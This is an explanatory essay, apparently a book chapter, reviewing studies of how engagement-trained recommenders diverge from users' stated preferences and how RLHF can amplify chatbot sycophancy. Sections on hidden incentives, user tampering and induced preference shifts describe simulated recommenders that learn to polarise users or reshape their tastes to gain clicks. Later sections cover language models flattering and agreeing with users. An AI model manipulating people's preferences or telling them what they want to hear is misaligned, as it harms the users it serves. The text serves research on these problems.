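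### Friends' posts on Facebook

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) looked for a gap between engagement and preferences in how people treat members of other groups. They suspected that people favour their own group more when they act without thinking, and that an algorithm trained on such behaviour would learn a bias its users don't endorse.

In a laboratory experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of 42. A stranger had recommended each film, and the researchers had randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested their race and gender. Some participants had fifteen minutes and were free to take their time. Others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film when the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and rushed participants were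 3.1 points more likely. But in a second experiment with 753 white men, the preference was small and not statistically significant in either condition, so the evidence that rushing people increases this preference is mixed.

The researchers then examined Facebook itself. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens while research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed, which Facebook ranks largely by predicted engagement. The users rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post on a scale from 1 to 7. The posts they wanted more tended to appear higher, but among posts they wanted equally, those by friends of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a difference of 1.11 places.

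For 436 of the American users, the researchers also recorded Facebook's suggestions of people they might know. People of the user's own race had no detectable advantage in these suggestions, and the data rule out an average advantage of more than about 0.2 places in the ranking. In a separate survey, users said they think more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about how to react to a post. These results fit the idea that the News Feed algorithm learned its bias from hasty behaviour, although the two algorithms differ in other ways too. The ratings also measured different things, because users rated how familiar a suggested person was, not how much they wanted to add them.

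Agan and colleagues compared stated preferences, the feed and reactions for 104 Facebook users. Friends of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten posts the user had most recently liked or commented on. The last figure partly reflects Facebook's ranking, since people can only react to posts they have seen.

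### Political posts on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing tweets for 806 American users of Twitter, now X. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

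On average, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). They wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD), and those tweets were angrier (by 0.75 SD). Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent would therefore have suggested that users preferred the algorithm, but would not have shown that they wanted its political tweets less.

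Twitter may not need the hostile posts to keep people engaged. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues moved posts attacking political opponents lower in people's feeds and found that people liked and shared posts as much as before.

More recent evidence suggests that some kinds of engagement are much better guides than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. They measured how important each user considered nineteen basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But from these accounts' posts, the algorithm tended to pick ones that expressed values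 the user cared less about, with a correlation of −0.15. The researchers also recorded what users did over the next 24 hours. The table gives the average correlation between users' stated values and the values in the posts they reacted to:

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply in order to disagree. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore get more posts like it, and reply to those as well. Epstein and colleagues say that experiments still need to test this explanation. They had only 961 reactions from 149 people, and about 7% of those reactions were replies. People may also want to read posts that don't express their values, for instance to find out what their opponents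 think.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing several kinds of behaviour, and expect deliberate actions such as commenting to be less biased than quick ones such as clicking. The low figures for replies on X complicate this suggestion. Writing a reply takes more thought than liking a post, but the likes were closer to people's values. A deliberate action is good evidence of what someone wants only if one knows what they were trying to achieve.

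### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

In the model with two selves, a user who keeps returning to an app must be getting something out of it, because his deliberate self decides whether to open it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) shows that even this conclusion may be wrong, since somebody can sensibly choose to use a platform and still be worse off because it exists.

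Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The choices could have real consequences, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. To leave while everybody else stayed, the average TikTok user wanted $55 and the average Instagram user $47. The researchers then told the students that if they could recruit two thirds of the students at their university, they would pay all the participating students there to leave. If the others were leaving, TikTok users wanted only $39 to leave too, and Instagram users $37.

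In the last step, students decided whether all the participants, including themselves, should leave. The average TikTok user was now willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something.

These answers are consistent. If life without TikTok on campus is worth $0 to a student, using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24. Being the only one to leave is $55 worse, or −$79. The student is right to stay on TikTok but would be better off if nobody used it. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked such students why they still used the platforms, the most common reason was fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary by the same team, adds that the average payment to remove TikTok from campus rose to $43 when the team included students who didn't use it.

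The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps to test whether the results simply reflected a dislike of technology companies or of seeing other people on their phones. Students also valued these apps less when everyone would lose them, but the value remained clearly positive. The samples were not representative. Only 57% of the students who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented. On average, students thought there was only a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would go ahead. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

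A record of how often these students opened TikTok would accurately reflect their best choice while others were using it. The researchers discovered their other preference by offering them a choice TikTok doesn't.

### Haste, politeness or ignorance?

Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the bias in Facebook's News Feed to automatic behaviour, in which people react to a post before thinking about it. This is plausible for likes and clicks, but it doesn't explain why students stay on TikTok. It probably doesn't explain angry replies either, since people may write those deliberately.

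Another possibility is that users prefer posts by friends of their own race but are unwilling to say so to a researcher, in which case their clicks would reflect their preferences better than their statements do. Agan and colleagues think this unlikely. They asked 50 participants what the study was about, and none mentioned race. To hide a preference, users would also have had to keep count of their ratings for each group over dozens of posts. Agan and colleagues add that if users had been giving polite answers, the results for suggested friends should have been distorted too. This argument is weaker, because users have less reason to be polite about how familiar somebody is.

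The Twitter study offers a better reason to think people were being honest. From the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, Milli and colleagues picked the ten that the user most wanted to see. These contained fewer partisan attacks than the algorithm's selection, almost entirely because they included fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both selections. People trying to appear fair-minded would probably not have answered this way.

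A feed based on stated preferences would not always be less biased. Agan and colleagues' ratings imply that it would show Facebook users more posts from friends of other races, but on Twitter it would show people fewer tweets from their political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may endorse their political loyalties on reflection, whereas racial bias is more often a reflex. If hearing from the other side is in people's interests, a recommender that followed either their clicks or their stated preferences would not show them those tweets. But Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and people might have welcomed tweets from their opponents that were more civil.

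People can also be honest but mistaken about what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people would like AI to draft their emails. They had GPT-5 write sixteen scenarios that varied in how urgent the email was, whether it was routine, how much effort it would take to write, and how important the other person was. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work each saw fifteen pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have help.

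The participants' choices depended mainly on effort, which correlated at 0.6 with how strongly they preferred a scenario. Urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when they ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first on average, narrowly ahead of effort. In written comments at the end, 66% mentioned urgency, though it had appeared in only about 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing.

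Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices with simple rules. A rule that weighted the factors according to people's own rankings was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for one that weighted them equally and 61.3% for one that used weights based on people's behaviour. Lai and colleagues conclude that designers of such systems should learn from behaviour instead of asking users.

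That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The differences are small, and the only behaviour measured was choosing between imaginary emails. The participants were also wrong about why they wanted help, but they may still have known when they wanted it. A Twitter user might know that he doesn't want to see a certain tweet but give a poor explanation of what is wrong with it. Asking people about particular posts, as the Facebook and Twitter audits did, avoids this problem.

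Kleinberg and colleagues note that people generally try too few new things, so their past choices overstate how much they like familiar things. An algorithm that learns from these choices will keep suggesting the same few websites. Users may be bored with these sites, but they can't name one they would like better if they have never come across it.

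## Can a recommender change preferences without representing them?

An algorithm that keeps suggesting the same few websites may change how much people like them. People acquire tastes partly from what they see, and a recommender determines much of what they see. If their new tastes bring in more clicks, or make clicks easier to predict, training can favour the change even though no part of the system represents what is good for the user.

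### A taste that grows with every showing

A hypothetical feed can show someone either niche posts about his hobby or sensational posts. He clicks on 60% of the niche posts, and this never changes. At first he clicks on only 40% of the sensational ones, but each one he sees makes him 5 percentage points more likely to click on the next, up to a limit of 90%. The table gives the average number of clicks if the feed shows only one kind of post.

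| Posts shown | Clicks on niche posts | Clicks on sensational posts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 15.25 |

A recommender that maximises clicks over five posts will choose the niche ones, and one that maximises clicks over twenty will choose the sensational ones. The second can learn by trial and error that a long run of sensational posts brings in more clicks, without being programmed with the fact that tastes can change.

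The calculation uses only click rates. The totals would be the same if the new taste made the man miserable, or if the "sensational" posts were opera recordings he was delighted to have discovered.

His new taste also makes him easier to predict. Even for a model that predicts his click probability exactly, the average penalty, measured by −log *p*, is about 0.67 when he clicks 60% of the time and about 0.33 when he clicks 90% of the time. A system rewarded only for accuracy would therefore also do better after his taste changed.

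### Predictions that change their target

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that thinks a customer may default will charge her more interest, for example, which makes her more likely to default. They measure how well a model does under these conditions by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

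Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Z for the data on a person, including what they do, and ℓ for the loss. D(θ) is the distribution of the data once the model is in use. Because this distribution depends on the model, the model can reduce the loss by changing people as well as by predicting better. In ordinary machine learning the data don't depend on the model, so predicting better is the only way to reduce the loss.

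Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but their equations also fit a feed. Suppose half the users are football fans. Without the platform's influence, fans click on 70% of football posts and everyone else clicks on 30%. The platform shows more football to people it expects to click, and this affects their interest. The true probability of a click rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the predicted probability is above 50%, and falls at the same rate for predictions below 50%.

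When a model predicts that the fans will click 70% of the time, they click 74% of the time. Engineers retrain it to predict 74%, and the fans click 74.8% of the time. The process settles at 75%, where the prediction is right. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it.

Yet the model with the lowest loss is one that exaggerates the difference between fans and everyone else, and thereby increases it. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none), the stable model's loss averages 0.1875. A model that predicts 83% for fans and 17% for everyone else averages only 0.1833. Its predictions are wrong, since fans then click about 77% of the time, but it makes everyone's behaviour less random, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it.

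Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best one are always close if the loss function is well behaved and people react only mildly to changes in the model. Without such conditions, retraining may never settle on a model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can also be far from the best one, and develops methods for finding the best one directly. These methods could be useful for forecasting traffic, but in a feed they would mean training the model to take advantage of its influence on users.

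Performativity also makes accuracy weaker evidence of understanding. *Mental AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a system that infers from someone's language that they are anxious and chooses its questions and advice accordingly. If the person later reports more anxiety, the system may have detected it or caused it, or the person may have picked up the system's way of describing them.

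### Incentives that training may or may not find

A system can have an incentive to change people without ever learning to do it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if the learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They worry that engineers may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, and then change the algorithm in a way that reveals it.

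In one very simple test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never learned this trick, because ordinary training corrects a model for its error on the current round, and the trick makes that error larger.

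Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training without changing what the models were scored on. In this common method, many copies of a model learn side by side, and copies of the best 20% periodically replace the worst 20%. Models trained this way often used the trick, especially in large populations. A copy that happened to sacrifice accuracy early on had lower errors later, so it was less likely to be replaced.

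A similar effect appeared in a simulated news service. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to come back. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way had caused more change than equally accurate models that weren't. Within a few hundred steps, the service had usually driven away all but one type of user, which was part of the reason its predictions improved.

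One remedy is to keep moving each model to a different group of users, so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it has caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

Designing an algorithm to ignore future rewards is not always enough either. In another test, one action earned half a point more immediately but lowered the next round's reward by a full point. An algorithm that maximised only its immediate reward should always have chosen that action. In three runs out of five, however, a standard algorithm chose the other action 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so most of its data on the other action came from rounds where the reward was already higher because it had chosen that action the round before. A recommender could make the same mistake if it mostly showed sensational posts to people who had already seen a lot of them. It would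 attribute the high click rate to the posts rather than to a taste it had created.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, start from two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A user's interests don't appear in the records, but they link what the system shows now to what the user clicks on later:

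recommendation → the user's interests → later clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if a system can get more clicks by influencing users' interests through its recommendations. They say the system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on simulated users, who each received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this effect on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation.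 Its only information about a user was six numbers: how many posts of each kind it had shown, and how many of each kind the user had clicked on.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side they were on. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and the recommender gave them centrist posts. The recommender used the same three phases with partisan users who had not appeared in its training.

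A rough calculation shows how this strategy can get more clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from a user whose click rate on them stayed at 40%. If ten right-wing posts got one click but raised that rate to 75%, the remaining twenty left-wing posts would get 15, for a total of 16. The advantage was small in the simulation, where a crude rule got about as many clicks by showing random posts for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Q-learning still learned the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it.

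By the usual test, this recommender represented something about its users, because its six numbers contained information about which side someone was on and its recommendations depended on that information. But it had no explicit estimate of how interested anyone was in politics, and nothing in it corresponded to whether they wanted to become more partisan. A system can evidently change people's preferences while representing very little about them.

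Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the results can't show how easily real people are polarised. They also chose simple Q-learning because it is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. Large platforms use versions based on neural networks, which have no such guarantee.

### Estimating shifts before they happen

Avoiding unwanted preference shifts seems to require more knowledge of users than causing them does. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a platform should estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it.

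They describe a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers **u**ₜ, and each item as a list **x** of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to the user, **u**ₜ·**x**. From the selection on offer, the user picks an item with a probability that follows the Boltzmann rule:

P(choose **x**) ∝ (share of **x** in the selection) × exp(β **u**ₜ·**x**)

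Nobody can observe **u**ₜ, so a neural network infers it. The network receives everything the platform has shown a user and everything the user has chosen, and estimates the user's next preferences. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, which the researchers compare with the real choice to train the network. Because the network learns how preferences follow from earlier recommendations, it can then simulate what would happen under a recommender that no user has used. It predicts a choice, adds it to the history, estimates the next preferences, and repeats.

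To judge whether a shift is worrying, one needs something to compare it with. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare it with how preferences would develop if people had access to all content and the ability to take it in. As a substitute they use a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural" preference shifts. They also compare each user's later preferences with their initial ones. The distance between the preferences a recommender causes and a "safe" set of preferences is

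D = Σₜ E[**u**ₜ·**x**ₜ − **u**ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·**x**ₜ]

where **x**ₜ is the item the user chose. In other words, it measures how much more the users value what they are consuming than they would have done with the safe preferences.

In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle. Suppose a user's preference has moved from 130° to 270°, and he chooses an item at 270°. If an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preference, this item is worth 1 to him now but would have been worth −0.77 at the start, so the choice adds 1.77 to the distance from his initial preferences.

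The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy with what they expected to see. Carroll and colleagues also made users more predictable in some parts of the circle, which gave recommenders an incentive to move them there. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. A third also planned ahead, but was rewarded for choices that would have suited users' initial and natural preferences as well as their current ones. The table shows how valuable users' choices were according to each set of preferences. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

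| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender did best on engagement, because it had moved most users to one part of the circle and then served them what they had come to like. Judged by users' initial preferences, its choices had slightly negative value. Its total was 35% below that of the short-sighted recommender, which was 40% below that of the penalised one. The penalised recommender's lead is unsurprising, since Carroll and colleagues trained it on this total. Its loss of engagement is more informative. They describe the loss as slight, but it was about 30% compared with the long-horizon recommender and 8% compared with the short-sighted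 one.

The short-sighted recommender moved users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far. Although its objective did not reward preparing users for later, what it showed them still affected their tastes. Even the random recommender changed users' preferences, though they stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

When Carroll and colleagues replaced the simulated users' true behaviour with the network's estimates, the method still ranked the recommenders correctly. However, it overrated the harmful one, a long-horizon recommender trained entirely on simulated choices. The network's estimates gave it a total of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

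The method assumes that the platform already knows how people choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind about the planner is unavoidable. If the assumed choice rule treats a lapse as a preference, as the Boltzmann rule does with the man who finishes his crisps, the penalty will discourage the recommender from changing it. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates remained good when the choice rule was somewhat wrong, but they could check this only because they had simulated the users. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, which may not be true of every real platform.

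### Evidence from real platforms

The best evidence that a real feed changes what people think is a randomised experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of only the accounts they followed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions. Their score on an index of views on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations relative to people who stayed on the chronological feed. For instance, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. But the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people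 identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had roughly the same political views afterward as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people had followed while using the algorithm. It promoted conservative posts, and its users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found that turning off the algorithm had no effect on political attitudes. Its participants had already been using the algorithm, so any lasting effect would have come before the study began.

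The result has limits. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may differ from other users. Compliance was imperfect, though 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The experiment measured opinions on current issues, which may shift faster than deeper political identities, according to the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study.

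Other experiments also show that ranking affects attitudes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalised rankings with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarised. It also describes field experiments in which moving hostile political posts up the feed increased people's dislike of the other party, and moving them down reduced it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on 9,386 social media users and reduced polarisation without losing engagement.

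None of these experiments shows that a commercial recommender has learned to change people because changing them increases engagement. X's algorithm might promote conservative posts because they get more clicks straight away, with the change in opinions as a side effect. To establish user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, researchers would have to know what the same algorithm would have learned if its recommendations didn't influence anyone. They can find this out in a simulation but not on a live platform.

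It can even be hard to tell whether preferences have changed at all. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Compared with a randomly chosen control group, people who received the campaign used the platform 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

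Luo and colleagues think that the campaign revealed an existing preference. In their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities, so it seldom showed them celebrity videos and never collected the evidence that would have corrected its estimate. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then added more such videos to their feeds. This is plausible and fits the finding that the feeds changed as well as the users. But people may also have come to like celebrity videos by watching them. In both cases, the platform would record few clicks on these videos before the campaign and many afterwards.

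Under both explanations, the recommender learned how to keep people awake from a campaign meant to get them to sleep, but the explanations lead to different criticisms of it. If users had always wanted these videos, the recommender had been showing them too few, whereas if it had created the taste, their clicks don't prove that it was serving them.

### Earlier, later and unanimous preferences

When a system changes what someone wants, there are at least two sets of preferences by which to judge the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she asks it to forget all that and order her a burger. If the assistant aims to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about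 her health. She could end up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

Carroll and colleagues model preference change with a reward function R_θ that depends on the person's state of mind θ, which the system's actions can change. They assume that everyone's preferences, and how those preferences change, are fully known, so the only remaining question is which preferences should count. They compare eight answers to that question.

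One option is to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which is roughly what a recommender does when it maximises total engagement. Suppose a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate the first conspiracy video −100, but after converting, he would rate each further one +100. His ratings total −100 after one video, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that looks three or more steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, that a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about if the average reward is higher afterwards than it could ever be before. The same reasoning applies to the sensational posts, since 0.9 clicks per post is more than 0.6.

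Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but makes users trust the recommendations less, and only a system optimized over a longer horizon is penalized for that loss of trust. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

Judging everything by the person's final preferences is worse, because a system could then change people in any way as long as they ended up approving. Standard methods for training chatbots on people's ratings come close to this, since raters judge an answer after reading it.

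Judging by initial preferences can trap people, even though it seems safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will try to restore his beliefs if he starts to have doubts. Judging this way also doesn't stop the system from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and urge him to continue for the rest of his life, even though he is miserable.

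Judging a recommender by the preferences people would have developed without it leaves them room to grow, but gives up on helping them do better than that. Tutors and therapists are useful largely because they change people in ways that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Forbidding the system to cause any change has the same drawback. One could instead treat one set of preferences as correct, such as the person's informed preferences, but then somebody has to decide which those are.

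Carroll and colleagues propose allowing an action only if every version of the person, before and after any possible change, would consider it at least as good as having no system. This would permit teaching someone to read, if no version of them would object. But Bob's two versions disagree so completely that the system would not be allowed to act. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which version's preferences count.

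### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) call "meta-preferences" in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes he didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that slowly gave him a taste for mushrooms would change his preferences in a way he welcomes, while one that protected his existing tastes would leave him with a dislike he wants to lose.

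Ashton and Franklin therefore object to using "natural" shifts as a baseline. A random selection of recipes might never lead him to like mushrooms, so the penalty would count a change he wants as a deviation. For the same reason, they think analysing causes alone cannot separate welcome changes from manipulation. Two people might acquire the same taste from the same recommendations, but only one might be glad of it.

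Most people are happy to develop a taste through their own learning and experience, but object if someone else produces it in them without permission. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users about how an item may affect them, as film ratings do to some extent, and let them decide. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. A user who saw that it had classed him as a fan of 1970s musicals could then report that this was a mistake, or a habit he would rather not encourage.

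This approach suits the man with the crisps, because his wish to eat fewer is probably more stable than his craving. Ashton and Franklin argue that a nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both.

A guilty pleasure and an innocent one can produce the same viewing history, so a recommender that respected meta-preferences would have to ask users which pleasures they would rather not have, store their answers, and use them to choose what to show. It would need to represent far more about its users than the six numbers that were enough to polarise them.

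Asking does not remove the problem entirely, because a system could change people's meta-preferences too. If a feed persuaded the man to stop feeling guilty about crisps, it would have his permission to recommend them. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this, and say that nobody yet knows how easy it would be to change meta-preferences.

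## What does training on user approval reward?

A recommender that respected people's wishes about their own tastes would have to ask them questions. Chatbot developers already collect people's opinions on a large scale, but their questions are narrower. They ask people which of two answers is better, or let them give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then favours the answers people approve of, and people often approve of being agreed with. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users more than the facts or their situation support.

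### From comparisons to scores

A preference model is usually a language model that developers have altered so that it outputs a single number, a score *r*, for each answer. They fit it to a large collection of paired answers in which a rater has picked a favourite. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

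If two answers have equal scores, the preference model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. Training reduces the average penalty of −log *p*, as it does for a language model, where *p* is now the probability that the preference model gave to the rater's actual choice. A preference model therefore also predicts behaviour, in this case a rater's choice between two answers.

Suppose a man wrongly believes that a mole on his arm is harmless. One answer agrees with him and the other tells him to see a doctor. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the agreeing answer, the average penalty is lowest when the formula gives a 60% probability that a rater prefers it. The preference model therefore learns to score that answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

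This formula is the Boltzmann rule from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to two options, so it allows only for random errors. It has no separate term for a consistent bias towards agreement, so that bias ends up in the score as if it were part of the answer's value.

### How a slight lean grows

In the next stage of training, the score becomes the target. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this stage mathematically (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In an idealised version, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

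new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher, so each extra unit of β multiplies its odds by 1.5. The table shows how often two models would then agree with the man about his mole.

| Strength of training β | Model that agreed 20% of the time | Model that agreed 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
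| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.75% |
| 10 | 94% | 5.5% |

If raters favour agreement by 60 to 40, training can thus produce a model that almost always agrees. The effect is much smaller if the model rarely agreed before training.

Training can reduce agreement with users even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Under weak training pressure, the direction of the change depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% prefer it in the tenth, perhaps because it is dangerous. The average is then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so training will reduce agreement. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make training increase agreement instead.

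Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, there will be more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answers.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more answers made the one they kept more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more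 truthful on the rest.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Early research also linked sycophancy to people's ratings. In 2022, Perez and colleagues showed that chatbots tended to echo their users' stated views, often more strongly in larger models and after training on preferences. A year later, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness.

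But most sycophancy may not come from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the average percentage of sycophantic replies across the three models.

| Behaviour | After training on text | After imitating example dialogues | After preference training | Final model |
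|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Is too supportive when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, when its developers were rewarding it for answers that a program could check.

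These results don't contradict the mathematics, in which training amplifies agreement only where it already exists and scores higher. In all three models' preference data, the answers that raters chose did look more sycophantic on average than those they rejected, by a measure that Yang and colleagues took from the models' activations. Preferences may also have influenced the models indirectly, because many of the example dialogues came from other chatbots that had been through preference training. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

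### The GPT-4o update

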